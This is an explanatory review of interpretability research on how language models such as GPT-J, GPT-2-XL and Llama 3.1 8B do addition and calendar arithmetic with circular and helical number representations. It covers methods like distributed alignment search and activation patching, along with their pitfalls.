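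The two algorithms make different predictions when α and β are opposite, as for 37 and 2 on the period-10 circle. The two points then cancel, so the Pizza gets no information from that circle, but the Clock can still use it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that which algorithm a network learns can depend on training settings alone. Finding the Clock in a small network is therefore only weak evidence that a language model uses it.

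### How much of the Clock has support in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J computes a + b in four steps. The model first places a and b on helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

The evidence for the first step comes from the patching and removal experiments. For the second step, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched 20 of the model's 448 attention heads and got 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. They sorted the 20 heads into eleven that carry the helices for a and b, five that write the a + b helix towards the output, and four that do some of both. They then replaced each head's output with values fitted using only the helices for its category, which kept almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect.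 This replacement is also an intervention, although it uses fitted values.

For the third step, they wrote a point from the a + b helix onto the last token. At some layers this worked better than writing in 27 principal components of the real activation. By those layers, then, the model represents the sum in a form that the helix describes well and that later layers use. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 also match the a + b helix more and more closely.

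The evidence about what goes into those layers is less direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the input to each of the most influential 1% of neurons as a combination of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. When they patched in these fitted inputs and set all other neurons to their average values, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. But the claim that layers 14 to 18 mainly read a and b, while later layers mainly read a + b, is based on which terms are large in the fits.

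Nobody has located the multiplication in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but say they couldn't isolate the computation. This is a serious gap, because any method that gets the sum right and stores it in the model's usual format for numbers would produce a helix for a + b, including the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table. The experiments give good evidence that GPT-J computes a third helix from two others, but much weaker evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm to do so.

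In the fourth step, patching single paths confirms that layers 19 to 27 have a strong direct effect on the logits. Individual neurons in these layers raise and lower the logits of answers in periodic patterns, but simple sines and cosines don't describe those patterns well. For Llama, even the a + b helix fits less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

### Removing the long or short waves

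If each period serves a different function, removing some of them should cause specific kinds of error. In the scoring example above, 42 would tie with 32 and 52 without the period-100 circle. If only that circle remained, 42 would score 1 and 43 would score 0.998, so small errors would become common.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260. They split each layer's contribution to the logits of the number tokens into waves. They then made the smallest change to the layer's output that removed either the waves with periods of about 10 or less, or all the longer ones. With no waves removed, the model got 99.7% of sums right.

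| Where they removed waves | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. The model's answers were off by less than 6 when the short waves were removed from the attention layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly determine its last digit.

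This division between attention and feed-forward layers is only approximate. Removing the short waves from the feed-forward layers lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when the attention layers are intact, but by more than fifty when the attention layers have lost theirs too, so the feed-forward layers evidently act as a partial backup. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers seem to contribute the most to building the sum at every period, so the split may be specific to GPT-2-XL or to its extra training.

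The waves seem to come from the number embeddings, the vectors the model starts with for each number token. Zhou and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on addition from scratch, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it fixed embeddings from a model already trained on ordinary text, it reached 100%.

### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain the same abilities differently. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than by using a single procedure. They studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

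In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late feed-forward layers were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", this neuron slightly raises the logits of 158 and its neighbours, while other neurons raise the logits of other sets of numbers that include 158. These increases add up, so 158 ends with the highest logit.

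Nikankin and colleagues listed rules of this kind and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy more on prompts to which the rule applies than on other prompts. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. Accuracy fell only partially because each answer depends on several rules and some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their rule. Switching off neurons from many of the rules that apply to one prompt lowered accuracy far more.

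The rule-based account and the helix account partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds whenever a + b ends in 2 follows a rule in the first account and detects a phase of 72° on the period-10 circle in the second. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 picks out a stretch of the number line, a role that Zhou and colleagues assign to the long waves. Many neurons of the first kind, each tuned to a different phase, could together carry out a rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports such groups in Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons at layer 18 fall into separate clusters and each cluster computes the sum for one period.

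The two accounts conflict over how general the procedure is. In the Clock account, one operation works for every pair of numbers, and mistakes come from noise or from reading out the result. The model's reliability in the heuristics account depends on which rules cover the prompt and how strongly they promote the answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

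Neither study's neuron-level evidence decides between the Clock and heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if its pattern overlapped enough with that rule, so a neuron from a true Clock could easily qualify. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each neuron with 27 adjustable numbers, which could also approximate many rules unrelated to rotation. They think the Clock might be one of several methods, so the models, especially Llama, could also use heuristics.

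### Setting phases in newer models

A more direct edit sets the phases of the sum at the last token and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Feucht and colleagues did this at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B with probes trained on addition, and used the same probes to steer its answers to calendar questions. They had to enlarge the radius of each circle tenfold, which they take as a sign that the phases alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

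The method doesn't work in every model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model that takes both text and images. Setting the phases made the intended number the top answer 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% of the time in Gemma, close to chance. They tried many layers and token positions in Gemma, so a badly chosen location is unlikely to explain the failure.

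Juan and colleagues also trained a set of directions in each model so that copying them from one run to another would copy the answer. They ranked these directions by how closely they matched the Fourier features. In Llama, the top 11 of 16 recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the top 11 of 22 recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and only all 22 together produced the full effect.

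The phase edit fails in Gemma even though its activations form a clear period-10 circle from about layer 35 onwards. One possible reason is that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas GPT-J and Llama use a single token for each number in these experiments. To answer "42", Gemma must first choose "4", and the period-10 phase is little help with this because it encodes the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected models with separate digits to need extra steps beyond the Clock.

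## Swapping a chosen subspace between two runs

Editing an activation with a circle or a helix requires a formula for the curve, but Juan and colleagues trained directions to copy Gemma's answers without one. The general method comes from research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out the same steps as a simpler program. It works on any variable a researcher can define, whether or not the feature is curved.

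### Checking a network against a causal model

A causal model is a small program with named variables. A researcher can set one variable and calculate what follows. For month questions, the program needs a starting month, a duration and an answer. The answer is the starting month plus the duration, wrapping from December back to January.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The network answers the base input, and the source input supplies a new value for one variable. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the base input is "two months after April" and the source input is "six months after October". Replacing April with October in the program's base calculation gives two months after October, so the program predicts "December". In the network, the researcher replaces the part of the base run's activation that supposedly holds the starting month with the same part from the source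 run. The intervention succeeds if the network then answers "December".

These two inputs make a good test because each possible mistake gives a different answer. "June" would mean the copy had no effect. "October" would mean it transferred the duration instead, since October is six months after April. "April" would mean it transferred the source question's whole answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions in which the network's answer matches the program's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the program. In practice, scores come from a sample of interventions and are usually below 1. They also need to be compared with chance, which is 1 in 12 when the answer is a month but 1 in 2 when it is yes or no.

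### Learning which subspace to copy

A variable does not always have its own neurons, though that is the simplest guess. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, a two-neuron network that computes "p and q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates the pair (p, q) by 20°, adds the two results, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the total is positive, which is correct for all four inputs.

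Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and we want to copy p. The program predicts "true". The base run's neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94) and the source run's hold (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the total is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the network outputs "true". The network stores p separately, along a direction that involves both neurons.

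Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions by training. Feucht and colleagues use the following form of it.

1. Choose a variable, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with a matrix R whose k columns are directions in activation space. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to one another.
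3. Run the network on a source input and store its activation, h_c. Then run it on a base input as far as the chosen layer, where the activation is h_o.
4. Replace h_o with h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o) and finish the run.
5. Calculate the cross-entropy loss. In the example this is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to "December".
6. Adjust R to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights frozen, and repeat with new pairs of inputs.
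7. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The k numbers Rᵀh are the activation's coordinates in the subspace. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, the coordinates after the edit are Rᵀh_o + Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o = Rᵀh_c, the same as in the source run. The part of the activation orthogonal to the subspace stays as it was in the base run.

The researcher still has to choose k. Feucht and colleagues tried 1 to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and the largest number usually worked best. But swapping a larger subspace can transfer too much. At a position that holds both the month and the duration, copying the whole activation would transfer both, and the network would answer "April". Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the subspace's size during training. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the coordinate's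 value comes from the source.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects in both pairs match or the objects in both pairs differ. Their causal model has one variable for each pair's comparison. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, close to the 0.50 expected by chance.

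### What a swap does to a circle

Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0° and each later month 30° further round. April is then at (0, 1) and October at (0, −1). If the subspace contains the circle's whole plane, the swap replaces April's point with the point the network produced for October. The researcher doesn't have to fit a curve or assume even spacing, because the copied point already includes any irregularity in the real ring.

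A swap also keeps the rest of the base activation, whereas Engels and colleagues replaced it with an average in their circle edits. If the network answers "December" after the swap, any trace of April left in the rest of the activation evidently doesn't override the swapped part in later layers.

If the chosen subspace has only one dimension, the swap copies only the circle's projection onto a line. The table compares copying both coordinates with copying only the second, the sine.

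| Base month | Source month | After copying both | After copying only the sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (0, 1) | October (0, −1) | (0, −1), October | (0, −1), October |
| January (1, 0) | July (−1, 0) | (−1, 0), July | (1, 0), still January |
| January (1, 0) | April (0, 1) | (0, 1), April | (1, 1), between February and March |

Copying the sine works for April and October only because they have the same cosine. January and July have the same sine, so copying it changes nothing. In the last row, the result is at 45° and is 1.41 times as far from the centre as any month. If the later layers' output is the month with the nearest angle, copying the sine gives the source month in only 22 of the 132 ordered pairs of different months, and there are ties in another 16.

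A circle would therefore give a low IIA with one dimension and a high IIA with two, but other arrangements of twelve points in a plane could produce the same result. A trained direction might score higher than the sine if the activations also separate the months outside the plane.

### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

DAS looks for any subspace that makes the swaps work, including one that works by accident. As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that got 50% on the matching task. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose, because DAS had enough random structure to search through that it could find some that partly controlled the output.

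In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe one way this can happen in a trained network. Their simplest example has one input x, three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs.

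Suppose we copy the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected first unit switches on the dormant second unit, but the result looks the same as if the direction were where the network stores x.

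Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the position of the names, one in that feed-forward layer's hidden units and one in the residual stream after layer 8. A successful swap makes the model answer with the repeated name.

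| What the swap copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward units: all of them | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

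The logit difference here is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's. A fall of 100% makes them equal on average.

The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that if the model uses a direction, removing the disconnected part of it should matter little. Removing that part from the feed-forward direction eliminated most of the effect. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the result depends on the layer's position rather than what it has learned.

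The residual-stream direction held up much better. It was also similar to the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. No direction in the residual stream was disconnected from all later components, so "disconnected" in the table means only that a residual-stream direction does not affect the three most important later heads. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS on the residual stream and checking the resulting directions in other ways.

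Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagree with the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they say that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part can reject good directions too. In the three-unit network, everyone accepts that the third unit carries x. Yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because an opposite change in the second unit can cancel a change in the third. If we copy only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is gone.

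This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and copying along it changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same rescaled remainder, so it passes too. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

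Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the experiments. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of the sentences right. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also be trivial. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components carry the signal, so changing one will rarely flip an answer. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream, so a researcher who went by IIA would have chosen the right location.

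Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL where a swap changed the model's answer about a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce one fixed answer, which many directions could do. This is a good reason to require testing on new inputs, which Makelov and colleagues did in the experiment with names.

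The three-unit network proves that a perfect swap can work through a dormant pathway, but the GPT-2 evidence doesn't show that such pathways often produce high IIA on new inputs. Feucht and colleagues ran DAS on the residual stream, where the problem seems less likely.

### Combinations that never occur

Even when the subspace is right, a swap joins parts of two activations that may never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid when copying single coordinates. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (r, 0) and the second from a point at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and outside the disc. The swap from April into January in the table above has the same geometry. The paper extends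 the proof to every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Copying the circle's whole plane solves this problem within the plane but not for the whole activation. Suppose a direction outside the plane encodes the season. Copying the plane from the October run into the April run would then produce an activation with October's point on the circle but the value for spring along that direction.

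To see how common such combinations are, Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those edited by three methods: adding a difference of averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

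Some of these departures are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, a swap can change its size without affecting the computation. Others can mislead researchers. In one small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between the classes to two ordinary class B activations turns both into class A. For one of them, the change happens entirely through a hidden unit that is inactive on every ordinary input of either class, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. In an extended version of the network, the same edit can also produce a third class, C, in contexts where the network would not normally choose it. A researcher who tested only other contexts would miss this.

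Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions are a special case of the same problem. Activations hardly vary along these directions on ordinary inputs, so any large movement along them produces an activation unlike those from ordinary inputs.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each edited activation towards a natural one with the intended values. For the swap from October into "two months after April", the target would be the average activation over prompts that ask about two months after October. The term is

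½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

where h is the edited activation, t is the target, and cos is the cosine similarity between them. When they gave this term a small weight in a Boundless DAS experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not fall.

Grant and colleagues also trained using a version of the term without the usual DAS loss, on a small synthetic network with ten classes. This reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and gave an IIA of 0.999, compared with 0.997. Subspaces trained this way on some classes transferred better to the others. This suggests that unnatural activations are a practical problem, though the evidence comes from very simple tasks. They warn that staying close to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

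### Why a swap cannot identify a shape

If a subspace passes these checks and gives an IIA near 1 on new inputs, we can conclude that its contents are enough to set the variable in the contexts tested, even with the rest of the base activation in place. The result doesn't show that the values lie on a circle, because IIA doesn't depend on how they are arranged.

To see why, let z be the coordinates of an activation in the subspace. A second network could store g(z) instead, where g is any reversible function, and undo g at the start of its later layers. The function could stretch the circle into a zigzag or put the months in random order. A swap copies g(z) from the source run, and the later layers turn it back into z, so every swap gives the same answer as in the first network. The two networks therefore have identical IIA, even though their representations can have very different shapes.

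When k is large, the number of dimensions also gives little information about shape. Seven weekday centroids can differ in at most six dimensions, so an eight-dimensional subspace can contain them in any arrangement. Allowing R to be nonlinear weakens the inference further. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that a flexible enough map can match a network to any causal model.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the subspace stores the variable the researcher had in mind. Geiger and colleagues used DAS on BERT, an older language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. A subspace for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", reached an IIA of 1.00. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace that held the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The larger subspace contained the two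 words, and later layers could work out the relation between them. The same search in the matching task gave about 0.50, so the network in that task did store the result of the comparison.

A subspace for the answer to a month question could likewise contain the starting month and the duration, not yet added together. It could also contain the answer in some form other than a point on the circle of months. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues could swap the answer month at the last token almost perfectly just after layer 18, but their probes didn't reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25.

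## Whether the model does its calendar arithmetic on the circle

To answer "What month is six months after August?", a model could take August's angle on the circle of months, which is 210° if January is at 0°, and rotate it by 180°. That gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, or February. It could also treat August as the number 8, add 6 to get 14, and work out which month 14 stands for. Both procedures give the right answer, and both would pass the test in which Engels and colleagues wrote a new day or month onto the circle, as long as the adding model gets its 8 from the circle.

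Rotation and addition produce different intermediate values. Two months after January and five months after October are both March, so rotation brings both questions to the same point on the circle. Addition gives 3 for the first question and 15 for the second, and these remain distinct until the model converts the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues looked for these intermediate values in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the model adds.

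The questions covered months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with durations of up to two full cycles. The comparison questions were ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

### Trouble after December

If Llama rotated around the circle, the step from December to January would be like any other. Feucht and colleagues counted January as 1 and split the questions by whether the month's number plus the duration went above 12. The model got every question right when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of the rest. Long durations explain part of the gap, because the model does badly when the duration is over twelve months. With durations of one to twelve months, it answered 82% of all questions correctly, which means it got about 52 of the 78 that run past December right.

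The size of this effect depends on the prompt. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Shahar Haim and Daniel McNamee gave the same model prompts that began "Let's do some calendar math" and compared only the logits of the twelve months. The model got 95% of the 144 questions right. Even if every error came from a question that ran past December, it would still have answered about 90% of those correctly. So although the mistakes suggest that Llama treats January as a starting point, they are weak evidence against rotation.

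### Where the month and the duration meet

Llama's answer depends on information that reaches the last token of the prompt in two stages. Feucht and colleagues copied whole activations between weekday questions and found that the duration arrives at layer 15. Replacing the last token's activation at that layer transferred the duration without the starting day 81% of the time. The starting day seems to arrive later, by layer 18.

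They used distributed alignment search to separate the variables more cleanly. They trained it on questions the model answered correctly and tested it on 512 other pairs for each task. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, for swaps made just before and just after the feed-forward layer in layer 18.

| Task | Starting value, before | Duration, before | Answer, after |
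|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues report over 95% accuracy for the calendar inputs, which slightly overstates the accuracy for the starting month and hour. Just after the feed-forward layer, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and the answer can be swapped instead. This layer therefore seems to combine the month with the duration. The same change happens in ordinary addition, although the two numbers are harder to separate there even before this layer.

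If the layer worked by rotation, its output should contain a circle of answers. Feucht and colleagues trained the same kind of circular probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found the circle across the layers at the token for the starting month or day, but they could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

This failure is not conclusive, because the probe uses only the five largest principal components. Engels and colleagues had already found no obvious circle of answers in the top components at Mistral's last token, where traces of the starting day and the duration obscure it. After they used regression to subtract everything that the day and the duration could each predict separately, a very clear circle of answers appeared at layer 25. Llama's layer 18 might contain a circle that the probe missed for the same reason. Showing convincingly that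 the model performs addition would require evidence that the sum itself is present.

### Moving sums between arithmetic and calendar questions

Feucht and colleagues got that evidence by patching between tasks. They joined the answer subspaces for addition and one calendar task, then copied the joint subspace's contents from one prompt into another.

If the model answers calendar questions by first computing an ordinary sum, copying activations from "6+8=" into any months question should make it answer "February". At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. Random guessing would succeed 14% of the time for weekdays and less often for the other two. For months, the patches worked about as often as the unedited model answers equivalent questions correctly. In the months and weekdays tasks, the patched model did not output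 the number 14 itself, so later layers evidently converted the copied sum into a month or weekday.

Patching in the other direction is a better test of rotation. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. More than 60% of the patches from months questions gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and none produced a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar sums are always small, so the model doesn't have to represent the hundreds digit for them.

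Questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. A months question with a sum of 3 produced the number 3, and one with a sum of 15 produced 15, although the answer to both is March. A position on the circle of months could not cause this difference, because 3 steps and 15 steps of 30° end at the same point.

The drop of about 80 points in swap accuracy for the starting month means that, just after the feed-forward layer in layer 18, a swap can rarely change the starting month on its own. This is evidence against the possibility that the copied subspace could contain the month and the duration separately, with later layers adding them in the new prompt.

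The patches also help to explain the model's mistakes. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched from questions about months that Llama had answered incorrectly, the output was the correct sum in 63% of cases. So for many of these questions, the model added correctly but made its mistake when converting the sum into a month.

### Setting the phases of the sum

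The helix studies suggested what form such a sum might take. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in several models, and *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Turning a digit's circle halfway round to add 5 to the digit often changed the number as intended.

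Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of a sum at the last token of addition prompts. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied these probes to calendar questions at layer 18, the activations again formed circles with base-ten periods.

They then used the probes to write in a new sum. Let h be the activation at the last token, and let w_sin, w_cos, b_sin and b_cos be the weights and constants of the two probes for period T. The edit starts from the current readings and their distance from the centre:

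ŝ = w_sin · h + b_sin

ĉ = w_cos · h + b_cos

r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²)

To write in a target sum n′, it moves the activation along both probe directions:

h* = h + (α r sin(2πn′/T) − ŝ) w_sin/‖w_sin‖² + (α r cos(2πn′/T) − ĉ) w_cos/‖w_cos‖²

If the two directions are at right angles, the new readings are exactly α r sin(2πn′/T) and α r cos(2πn′/T). The factor α sets the new point's distance from the centre, and α = 1 would keep the original radius. The formula follows the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The main text divides by the length of each weight vector instead of its square, which gives the intended readings only if that length is 1.

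For the question "What is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7 and the answer is July. To make the model answer "June", we set the phases to those for a sum of 6.

| Period | Phase of 7 | Phase of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° |
| 20 | 126° | 108° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° |

If the original radius on the period-10 circle is 1, the cosine and sine readings start at (−0.31, −0.95), and α = 1 would move them to (−0.81, −0.59). The longer periods are also needed, because 6 and 16 have the same phases for periods 2, 5 and 10, but 6 is June and 16 is April.

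On average across a task's prompts, the edit moved probability to the intended month, day, hour or number. The probes' training data contained no calendar questions, so the probes are unlikely to have merely fit a pattern in addition prompts that the model doesn't use.

These results depended on enlarging the radius tenfold (α = 10), which in the example sets the coordinates to (−8.09, −5.88). The enlargement may be necessary because other directions at the last token still carry the original sum, or because attention heads after layer 18 bring in more information about the original month and duration. Such a large edit also moves the activation well outside its usual range, and Grant and colleagues warned that an intervention there can work through pathways that are inactive on ordinary text.

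The results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January". If the phases fully determined the answer, the original prompt would make no difference.

Weekdays fit the account less well than months. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into addition, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were represented as 5. Phase steering gave the most consistent results when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, and they report no good explanation for this.

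The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, the sums from 10 to 16 stand for the days from Saturday to Friday. On the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the only ones edited in the weekday experiments, the numbers 0 to 6 have the same phases as 10 to 16. The experiments don't test this explanation. Even if it is right, the model must use other information whenever it distinguishes two sums that differ by 10, because those sums have the same phases on all three circles but stand for days three apart in the week.

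### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. Llama's feed-forward layers are gated, so each neuron computes two numbers from the activation and multiplies them. One of these numbers, the gate, first passes through a function that suppresses negative values. The neuron then scales its output direction by the product and adds the result to the activation.

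They selected neurons whose output direction lay largely inside the answer subspace for addition, using a cutoff chosen by eye. This gave 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The same cutoff gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28, and 26 for hours, 25 of them among the 28.

To test these neurons, Feucht and colleagues first set all 28 to zero. They then restored the 28 and set every other neuron in that feed-forward layer to zero. The table gives the accuracy in each case, with calendar durations limited to one cycle.

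| Task | No edit | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to addition, and removing them also lowers accuracy on all three calendar tasks. Keeping only the 28 causes errors mainly in sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff probably missed some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, accuracy is still well above chance, so other layers must be able to do part of the computation. Removing the 28 also lowers accuracy on other wordings of the calendar questions, although the model was already poor at some of those.

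Reversing the sign of the neurons' activity lowered accuracy more than removing it did, to 3% for addition and 15% for months. Reversing a vector on a circle shifts its phase by 180°, so this edit supplies a wrong phase rather than no phase.

In each period's group, every neuron writes a vector in that period's plane, and the vectors add up to roughly the right phase. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-10 group produces a vector near 72°, the phase of 22. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

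Rotation requires the model to multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this multiplication in GPT-J, but a gated neuron in Llama can do it directly. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one of their two readings mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the duration. In one of these neurons, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other reading is active when the duration is one more than a multiple of five. Both patterns repeat every five hours, and the neuron writes to the period-5 plane.

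This is closer to direct evidence of rotation than anything from GPT-J, but it is not a derivation from the weights. A neuron that responds to multiples of five could also count as one of the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. On ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both readings, so the clear division applies only to calendar questions.

Llama does seem to use circular geometry for calendar arithmetic, but with the periods of decimal numbers instead of 7, 12 or 24. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a post about the same work, suggests that the model shares one addition mechanism across several tasks because a network has a finite number of parameters.

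### A circle that stores the month

A model might use a geometry to store a value or to compute with it. The geometry stores a value if later layers get the value from the activation's position. The model computes with the geometry if an operation on the value, such as adding four months, corresponds to a movement through the geometry. The interventions by Engels and colleagues support the claim that the circle of weekdays or months stores a value. The results from Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 8B computes the sum elsewhere, in a different code.

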